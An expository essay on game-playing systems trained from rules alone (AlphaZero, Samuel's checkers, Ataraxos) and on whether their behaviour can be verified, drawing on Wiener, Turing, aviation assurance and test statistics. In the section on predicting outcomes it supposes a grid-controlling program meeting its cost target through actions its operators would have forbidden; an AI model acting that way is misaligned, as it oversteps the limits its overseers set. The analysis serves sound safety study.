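# Systems that learn from rules alone: what can be known about what they have learned and how they will react

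## How a program learns a game from its rules

In rules-only training, builders give a program the rules of a game or task and a way to score the result, but no human examples of how to do it well. The program starts by acting at random, then plays millions of times, scoring each outcome and adjusting itself slightly. In several games, programs trained this way have become stronger than any human player. Researchers have wanted to do this since Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, and they succeeded for Go and chess in 2017.

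The standard example is AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by a single procedure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program started from random moves and reached superhuman strength in all three games within 24 hours. People wrote the training procedure, which is short enough to follow from end to end, but no one wrote down how AlphaZero should play.

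### Policy, value estimate and tree search

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search algorithm. The network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a board position and produces two outputs.

One output comes from the policy, the learned function that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. In chess the network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. The other output is the value estimate, the system's own prediction of the final result from a given situation. It runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win), so +0.1 means slightly better than even. In symbols:

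(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p the list of move probabilities and v the value estimate.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which means trying out sequences of future moves before choosing one. Researchers count the amount of search in visits, meaning positions examined per move, and AlphaZero used 800 during training. On each visit the program starts from the current position and walks down through moves it has already tried, taking at every step the move with the highest total of Q and U. Q is the average of the value estimates found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that still deserve a look. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, give the bonus as:

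U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that people set. The program tries moves with a high probability early. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks, and the program keeps choosing it only if its value estimates are good. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages along the path before starting the next visit.

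Search makes the program much stronger. In AlphaGo Zero's final tests, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played alone, with no lookahead, and 5,185 when it played with search. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four. Anyone who examines only the network is therefore studying a far weaker player than the full program.

### The training cycle

The program trains by self-play, in which the same network plays both sides and so produces its own experience. At each turn, the program runs its 800-visit search and then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the visits that move received. The game continues until the rules end it and determine the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

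Every position in the finished game now becomes a small exercise with two correct answers attached. For the policy, the correct answer is the set of visit counts from the search, converted into proportions (π). For the value estimate it is the result z. The training program then changes the weights a little, in the direction that reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The term −π · log p grows as the network's probabilities move further from the search's proportions. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

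The program can improve by learning only from itself because its search looks ahead and the network alone does not. The search's proportions are usually a better guide to the position than the probabilities that went into it, so a network trained to imitate them improves, and the improved network makes the next search better. Information about what counts as success enters only when the rules determine the winner.

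The chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network. Those games make up AlphaZero's training distribution, which is the range of situations met in training and how often each occurred. The program's current policy largely determines which positions come up, without anyone choosing them, so a position that both copies of the program avoid will hardly ever appear. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero's search, for example, replaced a quarter of the network's move probability at the current position with random noise, so that any legal move might be tried.

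Even with noise, training can cover only a tiny fraction of the positions in a game as large as chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. AlphaZero's training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or roughly 2.9 billion. That is less than one position in 10³⁷. For the rest, the program relies on whatever general patterns its weights have captured.

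### One position, with numbers

Suppose AlphaZero, partway through training, reaches a chess position with four sensible moves. The numbers here are invented, but they fit the formula above with c set to 2.

| Move | Network's probability | Average value found by search | Visits (of 800) | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | 0.50 | +0.05 | 100 | 0.125 |
| Push the h-pawn | 0.30 | +0.30 | 676 | 0.845 |
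| Castle | 0.15 | −0.10 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Retreat the bishop | 0.05 | −0.40 | 4 | 0.005 |

The network puts half its probability on the queen trade, so the search explores that move early. The positions that follow are roughly even. Pushing the h-pawn starts with less probability, but the positions beyond it get better value estimates, so the search shifts its visits to that move. By the end, the queen trade scores 0.05 plus a bonus of 0.28, and the pawn push scores 0.30 plus a bonus of about 0.03. This kind of search settles with the totals almost level, and the better move needs hardly any bonus to match the other.

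The last column, the visit count divided by 800, is now the policy's training target. The policy part of the loss is 1.17 with the network's current probabilities and would fall to 0.52 if the network matched the target exactly. A single training step closes only a small part of that gap, because the network uses the same weights for every other position.

Suppose the program pushes the pawn and then loses, perhaps through a blunder forty moves later. The network had estimated the position's value at +0.10. The target is −1, so the squared error is 1.21, and training lowers the estimate. The policy target still puts 84.5% on the pawn push, because it comes from the search, not the result. One game is poor evidence about one position, so the method depends on such accidents averaging out over millions of games.

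What remains afterwards is a tiny change spread across the weights. Nothing in the cycle stores a reason for pushing the h-pawn.

### What people write and what they leave out

Silver and colleagues built little knowledge of the games into AlphaZero, and they list all of it. They supplied the rules, which determine the legal moves, the end of the game and the score. They arranged the input as a stack of grids matching the board, with extra layers for details such as castling rights and repeated positions. They scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, and they ended very long games of chess and shogi as draws. They also chose the shape of the network, the search method, the loss and the learning schedule, but these choices are not specific to any game.

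The list contains no openings or plans. It also omits the relative values of pieces, such as a queen being worth more than a knight, and what makes one position better than another. AlphaGo Zero's builders even dropped a ban on filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed gaps that keep a group of stones alive, which all previous Go programs had used.

Programs that learned only from the rules still rediscovered much of what human players know. In self-play, AlphaZero came to use each of the twelve most popular human chess openings. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that nobody had known. However, it learned in a different order from people, picking up ladders, the long capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons, much later in its training.

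Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was built with the opposite approach. Silver and colleagues describe this kind of program using the 2016 version of Stockfish, a champion chess engine with a very similar architecture. Stockfish's designers specified many features of a position, including material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the pair of bishops. They gave each feature a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program evaluated a position by computing the weighted sum. A book of openings covered the start of the game, and tables of exactly solved endgames covered positions with six or, in some cases, seven pieces.

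Stockfish evaluated the position at the end of each line of search by adding up named terms. An engineer could print these terms and see, for example, that king safety had lowered the score by half a pawn. This didn't make the program's play predictable, because its choices also depended on searching 70 million positions per second. AlphaZero searched only 80 thousand positions per second and relied much more on its evaluation of each one, but its evaluations have no named terms for an engineer to read.

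The scoring rule needs particular care because it is the builders' only statement of what they want. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the Go rules precise enough to score a game that stops before the players have settled their borders. Its test matches used Chinese rules, so it was tested on a slightly different game from the one it had learned.

### From Go to hidden pieces

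The earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had learned first from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself over three days and then beat that earlier version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day, so resemblance to expert play was a poor measure of strength.

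AlphaZero then applied the method to other games. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and it beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program that was both general and strong, whereas earlier champions had needed a specialised design for each game. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, also learns by self-play.

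AlphaZero still used the exact rules of the game each time it looked ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which searches in a similar way but learns its own model of what follows from each move. MuZero played the three board games at a superhuman level and set a new standard on a collection of Atari video games. AlphaZero could misjudge a position in its search, but the position always followed from the moves under the rules. MuZero's model is learned rather than written by programmers, so its search can also be wrong about what a move leads to.

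In these board games both players can see the whole position, but in Stratego a player normally learns what an opposing piece is only in battle. Each side secretly arranges its 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game by self-play and reached the level of human experts, though not of the very best.

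Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, surpassed them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it trained on 163 million games of self-play, about a thirtieth of what DeepNash had used, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. It then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout the match, according to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's online archive of the games. Niemeijer knew this and had three weeks to look for a weakness.

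The design of Ataraxos makes the role of the training distribution unusually clear, because the program in effect treats every opponent as a copy of itself. Besides its policy and value estimate, it has a network, trained only on self-play games, that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from those predictions and plays the candidate moves forward, using its own policy for both sides.

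Sokota and colleagues expected problems with opponents who play very differently, including humans. To help the guessing network cope with unfamiliar positions, they randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard technique called dropout. They also saw the effect of a badly chosen distribution in a smaller trial run, where progress levelled off when they replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones. Random arrangements are weak, and the network that chooses moves had also learned false assumptions about where an opponent's pieces would be.

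Researchers no longer need a large company to get results of this kind. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online strategy game with hidden information, using wins and losses as the only reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

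David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now wants to take the approach well beyond games. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, whose stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). He considers large language models limited because they are built from human knowledge, and proposes systems that learn from their own experience instead. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

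Most of the world lacks the exact rules and undisputed score of a game. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to strategic problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. In April 2025, Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a way around this, in which agents would use "world models", simulations that predict the consequences of their actions, and would keep learning for months or years in the environment where they work. MuZero already makes such predictions on the scale of a board game, but it learned from games that it could replay millions of times at no risk to anyone.

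## The argument that such a system cannot be verified in advance

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, not only the inputs tried. A specification states exactly what a system must or must not do. AlphaZero's builders could state the rules of chess exactly, but they left the strategy to training, so they had no statement of it to check before the first match. People worried about this long before any program had learned to play a game well.

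### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Alan Turing raised this argument in the paper that proposed the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a person (Turing, 1950). He estimated that writing out an adult mind by hand would take sixty programmers fifty years, so he suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought intelligent behaviour was probably a slight departure from that discipline, so he didn't regard the teacher's ignorance as a defect. He also thought that learned processes would never give complete certainty of result.

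Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), turned much the same observation into a warning. His example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would do so only after it had finished its task, too late to prevent harm. He compared the operator to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

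Wiener wrote that a "programming technique of automatization" takes away the designer's effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. That wording is broad enough to cover programs that do not learn, so he was not blaming learning alone.

He had a separate worry that people would give machines the wrong goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock. A machine trained on a war game with badly chosen scoring rules might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Verification would not solve this problem, because a system can fully meet a specification that is itself bad.

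Samuel's program was far easier to interpret than AlphaZero. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) says he gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of things that might matter in a position. The sense of direction included a fixed rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. The list held 38 other measures, such as the number of squares a side could move to and the number of kings near the centre. The program used 16 of them at a time and learned how much each should count, and whether for or against.

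The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with a later score based on looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the measures that had favoured the position. Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. After Alpha lost three games, the program treated Alpha's weights as faulty and set the largest to zero.

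After 42 games in a later series, the heaviest weight, 2¹⁸, belonged to a measure that combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. Kings on central squares came next, at 2¹⁶. At any moment the learned part of the strategy consisted of 16 named measures, each with a weight, whereas AlphaZero has millions of weights with no names. Samuel still could not have guessed the list in advance. In an early run of 28 games, at least 20 different measures held the top place at some point, and two of them returned with the opposite sign.

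Samuel disagreed with Wiener's article and replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

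Samuel's program gives this some support. He set the direction of the piece-advantage rule by hand. If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away. He also saw that a learner rewarded for keeping its scores consistent might settle on something useless, such as counting the squares on the board, so he kept the piece-advantage rule fixed to prevent this.

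Wiener returned to the point in *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963. He accepted that in one sense Samuel had built in everything the machine did, but argued that this did not mean Samuel had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he would have had no trouble beating the machine, but for a while it beat him rather consistently. Samuel learned to win again after some instruction and practice.

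Samuel was talking about where a program's behaviour comes from, and Wiener about whether anyone knows that behaviour beforehand. The rules of chess determine whether the first player can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Turing had already described the mistake of treating the two questions as one, which is to assume that as soon as a mind takes in a fact, it also knows all the consequences of that fact.

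Samuel never accepted this argument. His own program gave him little cause for alarm, since even the improved version in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* was "still unable to outplay checker masters". In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later writings an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained of people who blamed the computer for "man's failings". That complaint may be fair about blame, but it does not address whether anyone can foresee what such a system will do.

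### The argument in premises

Leaving the genies aside, Wiener's worry about understanding can be applied to a system like AlphaZero as follows:

1. No document states the strategy that the system has learned.
2. The situations it could meet are too many to try.
3. Tests therefore cover only a sample of them.
4. Real use brings situations outside that sample and unlike it.
5. So good results in tests do not establish good behaviour in use.

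The lack of a document stating AlphaZero's strategy matters less than it seems to. The weights and search code are a complete record of the strategy, because together they determine how AlphaZero plays in every position. But nobody has a version that a person could read and find fault with.

Verifying a system doesn't always require understanding what it has learned. Verification compares behaviour with a specification, and a specification can leave out strategy. For example, AlphaZero may be required never to play an illegal move. A few lines of ordinary code set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so an engineer can be sure the requirement is met without understanding the network. A requirement that AlphaZero never fail to win from a winning position can't be verified this way, because it depends on nearly everything the program has learned.

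The number of possible situations is enormous. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. However, in 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play leads to a draw without following every path. Ordinary software has huge input sets too. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and engineers trust it because they can reason about how it works. A large number of situations is a serious problem only when there is no way to cover them except by trying each one.

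In extreme cases, testing a system on some inputs tells us nothing about how it will respond to others. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its reply to an untried number from its earlier replies. Trained networks clearly don't behave like that. AlphaZero trained on only a tiny fraction of all chess positions and still went unbeaten against Stockfish, which would have been impossible if its training had taught it nothing about new positions. A sample does carry information about similar situations, and statisticians can say how much under stated conditions. But this works only if the network treats similar situations similarly, and nothing in its code guarantees that it will.

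In *God and Golem*, Wiener himself described a test that would, in theory, verify such a system in advance, though his interest was in how a machine might be copied. He proposed feeding the machine random electrical noise and recording the output. Given enough time, noise will come close to any possible message, so the record would show how the machine responds to anything. But even at a billion positions a second, a single pass through the 10⁴⁷ positions of chess would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

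The argument depends mainly on the premise that real use will differ from training, which is truer of some systems than others. In chess, no new piece will ever appear on the board, so anything unfamiliar has to come from an opponent who steers the game towards positions that self-play avoided. The builders of Ataraxos expected this problem with human players. Outside games, there is usually no such limit on what can appear. Wiener pointed out that nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game, and that the techniques of war would change before anyone had gathered enough experience. It is safe to assume that the use of such a system will differ from its training, but what the system will do then is an open question.

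Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "establish" means. If it means "prove", the conclusion follows from the point about samples alone, but it then applies to every tested program, including those that help fly airliners. If it means "give good reason to expect", the conclusion depends on how far real use differs from the tests, which someone has to find out case by case.

On either reading, the argument supports the claim that a good test record is not verification and that a learned strategy lacks the usual supplement to testing. It does not show that verification is impossible. That would require testing to be the only method available, but researchers can also prove some properties of some networks. Computability theory limits what a general method can do for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program.

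### What aviation software has and a network lacks

Developers of airliner software can't try every input either, so they supplement testing by following a standard called DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and write the code from those. They must also record which code and test each requirement leads to, and which requirement each piece of code comes from. If a reviewer finds code that no requirement calls for, the developers have to justify it or remove it.

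Suppose a requirement calls for a warning whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code might be a single line with two conditions. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, and here three tests are enough:

| Altitude | Landing gear | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 feet | Up | Warning |
| Below 500 feet | Down | Silence |
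| Above 500 feet | Up | Silence |

A few more tests near 500 feet would catch a mistake at the boundary. These few tests can cover every possible altitude because a reviewer can see that every altitude goes through the same comparison.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces this line with a network that has learned when to warn by flying millions of simulated landings, scored on avoiding crashes. It may warn at the right moment in every simulation, but the figure of 500 feet appears nowhere in it, and nobody can point to the weights that deal with the landing gear or say whether any of them are surplus. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised doesn't help either. Every input goes through the same series of multiplications, so a single test exercises nearly all of the code and shows almost nothing. The requirement can be traced only as far as a file of numbers, so there is no longer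 a reason to think that three tests could stand for the rest.

Tracing checks the code against the requirements, but it cannot show whether the requirements are right. If the altitude in the requirement should have been 700 feet, every link can be correct and the warning will still come too late.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on "learning assurance", a replacement for conventional assurance in systems that learn. Since nobody can trace the weights, the agency wants evidence about the process that produced them. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the training and test data cover them. After training, the developer tests the model on data it has not learned from, and again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The developer also has to give reasons for expecting the model to perform well on new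 data from the same conditions and to stay stable when its input changes slightly.

Learning assurance improves the sample and restricts use to situations that resemble it, but it does not supply the missing document. A reviewer who accepts the evidence has good reason to trust the model's usual behaviour, but still can't say why it gave a particular warning.

Rules-only training does not fit this scheme well. AlphaZero produced its own games as it trained, so there was no data set to inspect beforehand. A regulator would have to examine the simulator and the games it produced. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the framework covers data-driven systems, including supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). Rules-only training belongs to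 a third kind, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions.

The rules are also still at the proposal stage. EASA published the first set, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07, together with a concept paper labelled "Proposed Issue 03".

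### Expecting the win without predicting the moves

So far, "predicting the system" has meant predicting what it will do in a given situation. It is also possible to predict the outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. Most people who have lost to a chess program had no idea what it would play next, but were fairly sure that they would lose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write his story about a superhumanly intelligent hero. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains the idea with Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its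 moves in advance, but they still knew that it would try to win and that it was good at winning.

The entry adds a thought experiment that shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction. On every turn, a spectator gives a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations of both players on any single turn, but over a whole game expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If the spectator always gives the best move a 30% chance, RandomBlue will find the best move forty times in a row in only about one in 10²¹ games.

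*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes what this kind of prediction requires. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can be confident of getting there. The visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, and trust that the friend plans well and knows the roads.

AlphaZero meets these conditions unusually well when it plays chess. The scoring rule fixes its goal, and its match record is good evidence of its competence. Someone who only wants to know whether it will beat a club player does not need to understand its weights. Chess is a favourable case because only the result matters and everybody agrees on what counts as a good one.

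Predicting the outcome is much less useful when it also matters how the outcome is reached. The visitor may correctly predict that the friend will reach the airport in time, even if the friend does so by driving at twice the speed limit. Chess is a misleadingly reassuring example, partly because nothing that happens on the way to a win can hurt anyone. A program that runs a power grid could meet its cost target through a series of actions that its operators would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

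It can also fail because the score is a poor measure of what people want. Wiener's bottle factory had a clear goal and pursued it competently, and its owner went bankrupt. Greater competence makes the forecast more reliable, but the forecast result is still the wrong one.

A system that is competent in general may also not be competent in the situation at hand. Samuel's program soon learned to play a good middle game, but after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a particular corner of the board. Two kings against one is a win from practically any position, and the program's general level of play would have led a spectator to expect a win there.

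Strange moves are hard to interpret when a system may have gaps in its competence. When Deep Blue plays a move the spectator thought unlikely, the Arbital entry recommends concluding that it has probably found something better than the spectator's choice. When RandomBlue does the same, the spectator should expect it to lose sooner. A system with a gap in its competence behaves like Deep Blue in most positions and like RandomBlue in a few, and its strange moves look the same in both. An operator who has learned to trust those moves will accept the mistakes too.

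We can have a useful kind of confidence about what a system will do even if it has no clear goal and plays badly. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can know this because the program can only output legal moves. The code that rules out illegal moves provides the same kind of assurance. Designers lose this assurance as they connect a system to more of the world.

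### Hand-written programs and perfect copies

A sceptic could reply that this unpredictability has little to do with learning. Turing wrote that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency" about programs that people had written by hand, and he attributed his surprise to his own hurried calculations. Deep Blue's programmers wrote it largely by hand and couldn't predict its moves either. Any program that works out more than its author can will be unpredictable, as Wiener implied in his phrase about "automatization".

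This objection succeeds against the loose version of the argument, which holds that people understand ordinary programs but not trained ones. The two kinds of program still differ in how they can be corrected. An engineer could trace a bad move by the 2016 version of Stockfish to one of the named terms in its evaluation and change that term, knowing which other positions used it. When AlphaZero plays a bad move, its builders can train it further, but training adjusts weights that the network also uses for every other position. The training may well fix the fault, but the builders have to test the system again to find out what else has changed.

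Another objection is that a network is much easier to examine than most things whose behaviour people have to predict. Engineers can copy it, run it through the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, and read every number inside it at every step. If they also fix the random choices and the amount of search, the copy will play the same move as the original. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, since it says only that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up predicting its moves "without machine aid". With machine aid, they can easily predict a move by setting up the position and running a copy. Turing's challenge was much harder because the people he defied could see the program's replies but not the program itself.

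The objection is a good one, and most practical ways of checking a network rely on copies. Copies also partly address Wiener's worry about time, because engineers can let the car hit the wall in a simulator before anyone drives it. However, testing a copy shows only what the system does in the situations somebody thought to test, and the one that matters may not be among them. Nor does it show whether the system's behaviour is right. If a copy of a superhuman program plays a baffling move, its owners know exactly what the original would do but may still be unable to tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder.

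All this assumes that the original does not change after the engineers copy it. AlphaZero's weights stop changing when training ends, so an examination of the copy stays valid. The agents David Silver now proposes would keep learning while in use, making any earlier examination less reliable over time.

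## What a record of successful tests supports

Engineers who freeze a network's weights and run it through test games get a sample of its behaviour. If the sample is fair, they can calculate an upper limit on how often the system fails. They don't need to know how the network works, so the calculation applies equally to learned policies and hand-written programs.

### The limit after a clean record

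Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of games. Its chance of getting through one game without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take extraordinary luck. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so:

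p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

After 1,000 games without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 0.3% of games. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish without losing, so the same calculation limits its losing rate to about 3%, but only against that version of Stockfish and under the conditions of that match. Testers need ten times as many games without a failure to make the limit ten times lower. One failure in n games raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

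The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test series in twenty would finish without a failure. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict target can make sense. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target formally excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought was unreasonable.

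By the formula above, showing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy of the system. It would take 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and they thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten.

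Developers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the target this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often turn up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

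Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t hours without failure, the chance of getting through a further s hours is:

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, but it would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe more or less the whole claim before testing begins.

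That belief could come from the way the developers built the system, which is the kind of evidence EASA wants for learning assurance. But even a good process provides limited support. If a method has produced n systems and all of them met the target, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, far too low for a system on which lives depend. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

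Programs that play games are more practical to test. Butler and Finelli found that the required time depends on how often a system receives an input in service and how quickly a tester can try one. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and a tester can't speed that up much. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 1.3 years. At the pace of AlphaZero's training games, 3 billion test games would take about 26 days, though that pace relied on thousands of chips and a fairly short search for each move. For a program that only plays its own game, running enough tests is therefore not the main difficulty, and the value of the record depends on the assumptions behind the formula.

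### What can break the limit

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the system does not change, and that situations come up in use in the same proportions as in the tests.

Repeated tests can be completely dependent on one another. If two programs make no random choices and always start from the same position, they will play the same game every time. A thousand repetitions then count as one trial, and the upper limit on the failure rate after one clean trial is 95%. More often the dependence is partial, as when all the test games start from a few openings. Running many copies doesn't help if they all face the same situation, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistake.

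Developers usually change a system as soon as testers find something wrong with it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. They were writing about ordinary software, but the warning applies even more strongly to retraining, which can change a network's behaviour in any situation. Strictly speaking, a retrained network is a new system that the old tests did not cover. The old results are weaker evidence about the new network, but they still count for something because a lightly retrained network will probably behave much as before.

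With a simulator, the team can rerun all the old tests on the new version. This is well worth doing, but the results can mislead if the team keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose every version fails in 0.3% of games. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 games without a failure, so a team that tries twenty versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to a version chosen because it passed, so the team needs to test that version again on games that weren't used to choose it.

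The assumption about proportions matters most for a system that will leave the laboratory. Its overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each w is the share of games of one kind, and each f is the system's chance of failing in a game of that kind. Tests measure this sum with the shares that occurred in the tests. If the shares change, the failure rate can change even though the system is as good at every kind of game as before.

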